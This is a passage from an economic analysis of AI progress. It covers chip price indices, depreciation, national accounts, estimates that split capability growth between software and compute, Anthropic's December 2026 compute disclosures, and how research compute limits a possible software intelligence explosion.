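The chip price index, set to 1 in 2019, fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, a drop of 97%, or about 27% a year. By comparison, the price of information and communication technology fell by 77% between 1990 and 2001, also 11 years. When chip prices fall by 27% a year, a dollar buys 37% more each year, or 31% continuously compounded. This is somewhat slower than Epoch AI's figure of 40%.

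Part of the difference could come from the move to larger chips. If b₁ were 0.5, a chip with four times the speed would cost only twice as much. A buyer who switched to it would get twice the speed per dollar, but the year effect would not change, because the regression attributes the saving to the chip's speed. The periods also differ, and the Cleveland index ends before most of the Blackwell purchases.

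The index is more reliable for the whole period than for single years. Few chips have public release prices, and Luduvice and Pinheiro set statistically insignificant year effects to zero. The estimates for the pandemic years were especially noisy, but those at the two ends of the series were significant.

"Software as Ideas and Chips as Capital" estimates a stock of AI capital by dividing yearly investment by the price index, adding up the results and subtracting depreciation of 15.6% a year. The stock rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars. But the investment figures cover money that AI companies received through mergers, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings. Money spent on a merger doesn't buy chips, and start-ups spend much of their funding on salaries. The figures also leave out the chips that Google and Meta buy with their own revenue.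 The price index is therefore much more useful than the stock for measuring hardware.

In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, halving the price of AI capital permanently raises output by about 1%. The effect is small because AI's weight in production is still only about 2.4%.

### The research behind Moore's law

None of these series measures how much research the improvement took. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated this for Moore's law in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year.

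For research effort, they added up the research spending of chipmakers and of the companies that supply their equipment. Where a company also made other products, they used its patents to estimate the share that went to semiconductors. They then divided total spending by the wage of highly educated workers, to get the number of researchers that the money could have hired. This number grew by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, or about 18-fold in all. The returns to research are therefore

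r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5.

This shortcut gave a badly wrong answer for the chess engine Stockfish. It is much safer for Moore's law, because the number of transistors grew at a nearly constant rate for four decades, as it should on a steady path. If r is 5, each doubling takes only 15% more researchers, compared with twice as many if r is 1, roughly the value for software.

The estimate that r is 5 may be wrong for AI chips for several reasons. Bloom and colleagues measured transistors, whereas the model uses computing per dollar. Some of the recent gains in AI chips come from shortening number formats from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and designers can't halve the length many more times. If production experience contributed to Moore's law, 5 is also too high.

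Research on AI chips may also have grown much faster than 6.8% a year during the boom. If chip quality grows by 40% a year, an r of 5 implies that research effort grows by 8%. If effort has instead grown by 25% a year, dividing 40% by 25% gives an r of 1.6. But a few years of rapid hiring are unlikely to be a steady growth path, so that estimate would be no more trustworthy than the one for Stockfish.

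The future value of r is even less certain. If r remained at 5, ten times as much research would eventually make chips 100,000 times better, which is the ceiling that *GATE* sets for all future progress. But r will presumably fall well before chips improve that much, as transistors approach the size of a few atoms. An r of 5 summarizes Moore's law up to 2014 reasonably well, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much a very large number of AI researchers could improve chips.

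### Spending and the growth of the chip stock

Spending on AI chips was $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The table uses the same data to split the growth in purchases into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. The last row uses logarithms.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
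| Growth in spending | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Growth in computing bought | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Share due to performance per dollar | 15% | 57% |

Spending thus accounted for most of the growth in 2024, when buyers wanted far more H100s, and better chips accounted for most of it in 2025. Neither year is typical. Sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, following the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), spending accounted for 56% of the growth in sales. This split is approximate because the trend covers only 2023 to 2025.

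Sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has continued to slow since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Analysts estimate the installed stock by adding up past sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100s by its 8-bit speed, so a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the bit-weighted measure used in the table, the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 had the computing power of about 22 million H100s, and 71% of this was sold in 2025. Some of these chips were not yet running at the end of 2025 because installation takes time.

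For 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate, published in November, that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, compared with a tripling in 2025. The sales trend implies similar growth. If purchases in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025 and chips wore out at 20% a year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold. Both figures use much the same sales data, but counting data centres could provide an independent check. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* already covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites.

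Even if servers and buildings doubled the $196 billion spent on chips in 2025, the total would be below 0.4% of world output.

### How long chips last

Companies spread the cost of a server over several years in their accounts, and they have to decide how many. Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened this period from four years to six in the early 2020s. In January 2025, Meta moved to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the period from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development.

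These periods are within the three to six years that Epoch AI considers a likely lifespan for Nvidia's AI chips. If a constant share of chips fails each year, the average life in years is one divided by that share, so a life of three to six years means annual wear of 33% to 17%. Davidson and colleagues use 20%, which gives an average life of five years, and GATE uses 30%, which gives a little over three. Luduvice and Pinheiro use 15.6%, which gives 6.4 years, slightly longer than Epoch AI's range.

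Market prices fall much faster than these lives suggest. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting its H100 servers by 44%, although the chips could do as much work as before. Sales of new chips show the same obsolescence. Buyers spent $23 billion on the H100 and its successor, the H200, in the third quarter of 2024, but only $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

A company that bought an H100 for $30,000 at the start of 2023 could have bought the same computing capacity in GB300s for about $11,200 at the end of 2025. Under a six-year schedule with equal yearly charges, the company would still value the chip at about $16,000 in its accounts. The schedule may therefore be a poor guide to the chip's value over time, even if six years is a fair estimate of how long it will work. The actual resale price could be higher than $11,200 if new chips were scarce, or lower because the old chip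 uses more power and has fewer years left.

The fall from $30,000 to $11,200 is a continuous rate of 36% a year, nearly the same as the growth of chip quality in the model. An analyst who adds this 36% to wear of 20% and uses the 56% total in the equation for the chip stock counts chip progress twice. On the balanced growth path of the previous section, this error understates the stock by more than a third but doesn't affect its growth rate.

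Luduvice and Pinheiro's stock could have this problem, because they adjusted investment for quality but took the 15.6% rate from another study, and that rate may include some obsolescence.

Owners who are short of electricity have a strong reason to retire chips that still work. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, new chips do 5.4 times as much work per watt as five-year-old ones. An old generation can also become a small share of the stock even if owners retire none of it. Epoch AI found that, at the past growth rate of Nvidia's total computing power, older generations make up less than half of the total about four years after their introduction.

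Uncertainty about chip lifetimes matters less while chip purchases are growing quickly. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, raising the wear rate from 15.6% to 30% makes the chip stock only 12% smaller. If purchases grow at the balanced path's continuous rate of 40%, the same change makes it 21% smaller.

### AI in the national accounts

Official statistics have no separate category for AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a combination of software, data and compute, which statisticians record under existing types of asset. Chips are the simplest part to record, since statisticians count a cloud company's chip purchases as investment in equipment. The paper puts worldwide revenue from AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, compared with $72 billion from AI software and services.

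In principle, a model that a company trains for its own long-term use also counts as an investment. Statisticians usually value such assets at their production cost, including computing. If a company doubles its spending on chip time for a training run, its recorded software investment rises even if its algorithms are no better. The software asset in the accounts is therefore very different from the level of software in the formula for AI labour.

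Cloud contracts make it harder to see who is using the chips. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year to use a model over the internet. Statisticians record this as a current expense, like electricity. They record the chips as an investment by the cloud company, perhaps in another country, so the hospital seems to have no AI capital. Bontadini and colleagues propose treating such payments as rent on a "shadow" stock of capital. If holding a dollar's worth of chips costs 62 cents a year (6% interest, 20% wear and a 36% fall in price), $1 million would cover the yearly cost of about $1.6 million of chips. However, some of the hospital's payment goes to the model and to profit, and a single bill does not show how much.

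The draft's formula for this holding cost subtracts the price decline, but by the draft's own definitions the decline should be added, as it is here. Subtracting it would make the yearly cost of holding a chip negative.

Under the 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts, statisticians should record dedicated cloud hardware as the customer's investment if the customer has a long-term contract for it and bears the risk of operating it. Software licences of a year or more also count as the customer's assets, wherever the software runs. But most customers pay for AI by use, and these payments remain current expenses.

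This makes little difference to the world's total stock of chips, since statisticians still count each chip once, under its owner. The accounts are much less useful for dividing the stock among industries. They understate the income from AI capital in industries that rent it and overstate that income among providers. The errors roughly cancel in the total, unless providers earn unusually high profits.

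Bontadini and colleagues also built a price index for AI services, using the launch prices of 19 leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. The price of processing a given amount of text fell by 24.5% a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 56%.

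The adjustment for capability is questionable because the index has no natural zero. A rise from 130 to 150 counts as a 15% improvement, but if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same rise would be from 30 to 50 and count as 67%. Even a perfect index of this kind could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

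## How much capability growth comes from software and how much from compute

Better algorithms and cheaper chips can both lower the price of training a model, so researchers compare models' capabilities with the number of operations used to train them. If two developers use the same number of operations a year apart and the second gets a better model, the improvement must have come from something other than training compute. Researchers call this improvement software progress or algorithmic progress. It includes better model designs and training methods, and usually better data.

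### Software progress as a fall in compute

The usual equation is

capability = k × ln(F) + b.

F is the number of training operations, k is the capability gained when ln(F) rises by 1 (which takes 2.7 times the compute), and b is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose k is 0.2 and researchers raise b by 0.2 in a year. A developer can then reach last year's capability with 2.7 times less compute. In general,

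yearly software gain = e^(yearly change in b / k).

Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to Solow's growth accounting. Like Solow's residual, the software gain absorbs every mistake in measuring the inputs.

For several years, the standard estimate of software progress was about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho that used data on hundreds of language models. The study put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which averages 2.5-fold a year.

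The main weakness of such historical fits is that compute and algorithms improved together. The best-funded developers used the newest methods on the largest clusters, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this might lower the total by about a factor of ten, which would make the average twofold a year.

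### The sixfold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this problem, along with a second one. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. A long series therefore has to combine many tests. The researchers assumed that a model's score depends on its capability, C, and on the difficulty of the test, D:

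score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, and α describes how sharply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale.

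The next step was to estimate k. Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models from Meta. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the slope isn't mixed up with better algorithms. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the software gain was

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year.

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

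| Family used for k | k | Yearly software gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that compute adds little capability, so more of the observed progress is attributed to software. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range is 1- to 50-fold. Each k is estimated from only four models. Sixfold is imprecise, but it is a better central estimate than threefold for recent years because it covers newer models and separates software from compute more cleanly.

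The same data allow a rough check. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and subtracting 0.297 for software leaves about 0.253 for compute. With a k of 0.168, training compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to produce that gain. Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth for leading language models, which is close, although the two frontier series don't cover exactly the same models.

### Catching up with the frontier

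Some analysts put software progress much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year. They are estimating "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. If one company needs 10^25 operations to reach a capability first, and a competitor matches it a year later with 2 × 10^23, the catch-up gain is 50-fold.

Much of the dispute is about what such a comparison should count. The competitor may have trained its small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), and the 2 × 10^23 does not include the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason. Their result also depends on which models they follow. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

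A high catch-up rate is therefore compatible with sixfold progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a small company could afford today's best capabilities, since it doesn't matter to that company who paid for the larger model. The frontier rate is better for dividing the growth of the best models between software and compute.

### Dividing growth among software, chips and spending

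Since capability depends on the logarithm of compute, a sixfold software gain and a fivefold increase in training compute together have the same effect as a 30-fold increase in compute. We can separate chip quality from spending using Epoch AI's estimate that computing per dollar has grown 49% a year.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6.0 | 1.79 | 53% |
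| Chip quality | 1.49 | 0.40 | 12% |
| Spending on each training run | 3.4 | 1.21 | 36% |
| Total | 30 | 3.40 | 100% (rounded) |

Spending includes anything that adds chip time at given chip prices, such as renting a larger cluster or running it for longer. With the older threefold estimate for software, the shares would be 41% for software, 15% for chip quality and 45% for spending. The 1- to 50-fold range from Ho and colleagues allows a software share between zero and 71%. The older estimate of training-compute growth that Gundlach and colleagues use, 4.1-fold a year, changes the result much less, raising the central software share from 53% to 56%.

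Part of the growth in spending can't continue for long. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the world's AI computing capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold. If a developer's own capacity grew at the same rate as the world's, about a third of the spending term came from giving a single run a larger share of that capacity or from longer runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI reached this limit. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 for a run of 10^27 operations, the size the trend implied for GPT-5. Using that many chips for months would have left too few for customers and experiments.

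OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With a k of 0.168, a gain of 0.56 would normally take 28 times the compute. By this accounting, software contributed more than the entire improvement, because pretraining compute fell. That somewhat overstates the role of ideas, because OpenAI also used compute on later stages of training and GPT-5 uses far more compute per answer at its highest setting.

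The extra computing per answer is a problem for the whole method. In the formula for AI labour, software is the amount of work done per unit of inference compute. A model that solves harder problems by thinking ten times as long is more capable, but it also uses ten times the chip time. If we count only training compute, we attribute the improvement to software.

### Has software's share risen?

Software's share of capability growth may have changed over the years, which an average would not show. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier and found that capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, it contributed about 0.27 units a year in both periods. On that assumption, software improved 1.6-fold a year in the first period and 12-fold a year in the second, and its share of the growth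 rose from 23% to 61%.

The break is uncertain, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and growth in a separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, so some of the apparent rise in software progress probably comes from models reasoning for longer.

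*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, which is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 60% share implies an 11-fold yearly software gain, and an 80% share implies a gain of more than 600-fold. The 80% share is plausible only if training compute has been growing much more slowly, as recent disclosures suggest it has at one leading company.

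### Anthropic's figures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data that AI companies usually keep secret, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist had released similar data and suggested that companies use them to set common limits on progress.

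Both sets of data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures.

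| Model | Year | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model of November | 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The models' capability is only loosely connected to their loss. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, capability rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. It rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while loss fell by 0.002, and by almost the same amount from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, while loss fell by 0.011. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

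AECI scores convert fairly well into the units of Ho and colleagues. The four OpenAI models that appear in both sets of results lie close to a straight line, at about 30 AECI points per unit. With the Llama value of k, the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet was equivalent to using about eight times the pretraining compute, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to using about 80 times. An analyst who measured capability by pretraining loss would have found almost no progress between those models.

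The gains from o1 and o3 come partly from compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute and so does reasoning at length before answering. An analyst who knows only how much compute was used in pretraining will attribute the rest of the gains to software.

### Faster pretraining in 2026

Pretraining has recently improved faster, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, compares 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out part of the company's code. Loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores.

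The change at Anthropic looks smaller, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for the unreleased November model. That is a rate of 0.043 a year, about 1.6 times the 0.027 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison slightly overstates the speedup, because it dates the older models by their release and the newest one by its internal use. The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

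A faster fall in loss could come from better methods, larger training runs or both, so it isn't necessarily a sign of faster software progress. OpenAI's losses don't come with the compute figures needed to separate these causes.

### Fewer than 10^26 operations

Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 training operations, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This rules out one possible explanation for the low figure, that Anthropic had moved a large amount of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

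The limit of 10^26 operations is low compared with the trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute. Starting from GPT-4's roughly 10^25 operations in March 2023, that trend reaches 2.8 × 10^27 by September 2026, at least 28 times as much as most of the new Claude models used. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit its pace of research.

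A hypothetical developer used 10^25 operations to train its best model in March 2023 and 10^26 in September 2026, so its training compute grew 1.9-fold a year. If its models improved at the frontier's average rate of 0.55 units a year, which is equivalent to a 26-fold annual increase in compute, then software improved about 14-fold a year and accounts for 80% of the capability growth. Chip quality accounts for 12% and spending for 8%. If the 2026 model had used less compute, software's share would be higher.

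It is less clear whether this describes Anthropic itself, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, notes that Anthropic may have used more than 10^26 operations for Mythos and Fable, its largest and most capable models. Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its competitors. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company believes it does, though it can't see their data. The comparison by Mertens and colleagues used earlier models and was too imprecise to confirm or refute such an advantage.

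The compute total for a single training run also leaves out experiments and producing synthetic training data. A developer can therefore keep each run below 10^26 operations while its total chip use grows quickly. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

As software improves, a fixed compute threshold for regulation covers fewer of the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 training operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. If software improves sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

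### What happens when outsiders overestimate compute

McCandlish said that outsiders commonly overestimate Claude's training compute. Nesov, for instance, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models and lowered the estimate after the disclosure.

Such errors make software progress look too slow. Suppose a model from 2024 took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and its successor two years later is 1.1 capability units better. With a k of 0.168, that improvement is equivalent to using about 700 times the compute. If an analyst believes the new model took 3 × 10^26 operations, compute explains a factor of 10 and software a factor of 70, or 8.4-fold a year. If the developer used only a quarter of that, compute explains a factor of 2.5 and software a factor of 280, or 17-fold a year.

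The error has this effect only because it grew between the two dates. If the analyst had overestimated both models' compute fourfold, the ratio between them would be correct, and so would the estimated software gain. The December disclosure doesn't by itself show that the sixfold estimate is too low, because that estimate predates the 2026 models and takes its k from Llama models, which Anthropic's secrecy doesn't affect. The disclosure does suggest that anyone who extends the series through 2026 with guessed compute figures is likely to understate Anthropic's software progress.

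### Algorithms that pay only at large scale

All of these splits assume that a software improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most individual innovations, such as a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them gave a predicted saving of 21.7-fold over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece after another, but the researchers saved only 7.9-fold when they combined all the changes. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with 22,000-fold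 in the historical estimate.

They propose scale as the explanation. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. A second large gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of it into bigger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

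Extrapolated to 2023 compute, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined together yield a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope could change it a great deal. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at 10^16 operations, about a billionth of GPT-4's total. There is also some contrary evidence, since *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed the benefit of scale itself to improve gradually over time and found an effect close to zero. But that test measured smooth change across many models, so it could easily miss one large jump to a new design. The finding that some major algorithms depend on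 scale seems sound, but the exact 88% figure deserves little weight.

### The choice of reference

The split between software and compute is ambiguous, even with perfect data, when the benefit of a software improvement depends on the scale of training. For example, a new method might be worth 10 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 100 times in a run of 10^24. If developers adopt it at the smaller scale and then invent nothing more for four years, while their training compute grows tenfold a year, their software appears to improve 1.8-fold a year when measured against the old method but not at all when measured against the new one.

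The extra gain required both the new method and the money spent on larger runs. Software accounts for 20% of the growth over the four years by the first measure and none of it by the second. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that the steady yearly progress reported in earlier studies may mostly reflect steady growth in compute.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Capability is then, in effect, the smaller of algorithms and compute. If compute is at 50 and algorithms are at 100, doubling the algorithms adds nothing. Adding logarithms to find each input's share makes no sense here, because progress needs both. Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence against a model that simply multiplies algorithms by compute as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments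 this small. Actual algorithms probably fall between this model and the extreme case, since many of the smaller innovations worked equally well at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Davidson's reply

If much of past software progress depended on growing compute, research by AI on a fixed stock of chips would produce less progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but argues that the correction is probably small. Davidson is also the first author of the NBER model, in which the outcome depends on r. Anything that inflates the estimate of software progress also inflates the shortcut estimate of r.

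In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company reports a 3.3-fold software gain. Some of that gain appears only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove this part, the company can train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

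The split between software and compute depends on the reference scale. Using the same figures, the new model has the effect of ten times the 2025 compute. Software accounts for 52% of that gain if the company measures software's contribution at the larger scale, and 40% at the smaller one.

Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between an algorithm's discovery and its measurement. In the example, suppose that compute and scale-dependent gains build up evenly over the year. If the company measures every four months and multiplies the three results, it gets a yearly gain of 2.75-fold instead of 3.3-fold, which removes two thirds of the error on a log scale. Monthly measurements would give about 2.56-fold, close to the correct 2.5-fold.

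This is a good answer to the objection in principle, but it depends on a guess about what companies do. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it. The objection still applies to public estimates that compare models several years apart. The 22,000-fold figure is the clearest example, because it compares algorithms across a very large increase in compute.

Even a small error can matter when r is close to 1, the threshold for accelerating progress in Davidson's example. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's research inputs at 1.15 a year. Combined with Davidson's invented gains, that gives an r of 1.05 with yearly measurement, 0.88 with measurement every four months, and 0.80 at constant compute. Measuring every four months makes only part of the correction, but it is enough to move r below the threshold.

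### The 110% in the model

Davidson and colleagues' continuous growth rate of 110% a year for software equals almost exactly a threefold gain each year (ln 3 is 1.099), so it matches the older estimate.

With the sixfold estimate, software would grow 179% a year. Combined with the 40% growth of the chip stock on the balanced path, AI labour would grow about ninefold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The inferred growth of research effort would rise in the same proportion as software growth. Ho and colleagues' range of 1- to 50-fold corresponds to software growth of 0% to 391% a year. The 110% figure is therefore consistent with the evidence, but it is more likely too low than too high for the period since reasoning models arrived.

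## Chips as an input to software research

Software growth, whether 110% a year or 179%, has to come from research, and much of AI research consists of experiments on chips. A team testing an idea for a better optimiser, for example, trains models of several sizes with both the old optimiser and the new one, then compares the results. Such experiments require rival capital, even though any discovery they produce is nonrival.

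The NBER model of Davidson and colleagues leaves out these experiments. Chips in its research sector only run AI researchers, so research effort depends on the amount of human and AI labour, not on how much computing power researchers have for experiments.

### Adding research compute

The ideas production function needs only one change. Research effort, R, was the number of researchers. It now depends on research labour, L, which includes both people and AI, and on research compute, K_R, which runs the experiments. A simple form is

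R = L^0.55 × K_R^0.45.

If progress is proportional to R, doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 1.37, and doubling both doubles it.

The exponent of 0.55 for labour matches a guess that Thomas Kwa made in a note for METR (2026). Kwa guessed that AI would double Anthropic's pace of research once it made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive, and 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. Anthropic's researchers were producing far more code with AI, but the company estimated its overall research speed-up at well below twofold. Kwa's explanation was that research needs compute as well as labour. The exponent of 0.45 for compute has less support, because it follows only if doubling both inputs doubles progress.

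Doubling software, S, has the same effect on AI labour as doubling chips, but it raises research effort by less because experiments also need chips. Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with 100 units of compute. With these exponents, the best split is 55 units for AI researchers and 45 for experiments. If the laboratory doubles its chips, it can double both uses, and research effort doubles. If it doubles S instead, AI labour doubles but experiments get no more chips, so research effort rises by only 46%.

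Better software can also reduce the compute needed for experiments, since a training method that halves the compute for a given model also halves the compute for testing ideas on that model. But laboratories tend to use the freed compute to train better models, and then they want to test their ideas on those.

### How far labour can replace experiments

With these exponents, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. That may be too generous. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute is 0.5, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, research effort is

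R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K_R).

Ten times the labour then gives only 1.8 times the progress, and no amount of labour gives more than 2. The table compares the two forms with a third, whose elasticity of 2.58 is one of the two estimates for AI laboratories described below. Research compute is fixed in all three.

| Increase in research labour | Progress, elasticity 0.5 | Progress, elasticity 1 | Progress, elasticity 2.58 |
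|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The question is hard to settle from experience because, as the first row shows, a laboratory that doubled its staff would see much the same result in every column. The results would differ clearly only with a very large increase in labour, such as AI might bring.

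The ceiling also depends on the weight of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1 divided by that weight. Compute's share was 0.67 in the rough OpenAI budget that Ho and Whitfill used. With that share as the weight, unlimited labour would raise progress by only 50%.

The elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute could plausibly be high or low. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, which saves compute. But they eventually have to test their ideas at a scale where those ideas matter, and more thinking can't replace those tests.

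In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out the consequences for a laboratory in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress accelerates without limit when the returns to research, r, are above 1, the same threshold as without research compute. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent. With an exponent of 0.55 that threshold is 1.8, near the top of the central estimates for frontier AI, and with OpenAI's spending weights it is 3. If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a human team of constant size would be enough to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

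### How capital-intensive AI research is

Most research uses little capital. In 2020, American universities spent around 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software, and even in physics the share was only about 15%. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) compared these fields with deep learning. They collected the computing costs and performance of 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer vision tasks, and estimated each research team's skill from its members' publication records.

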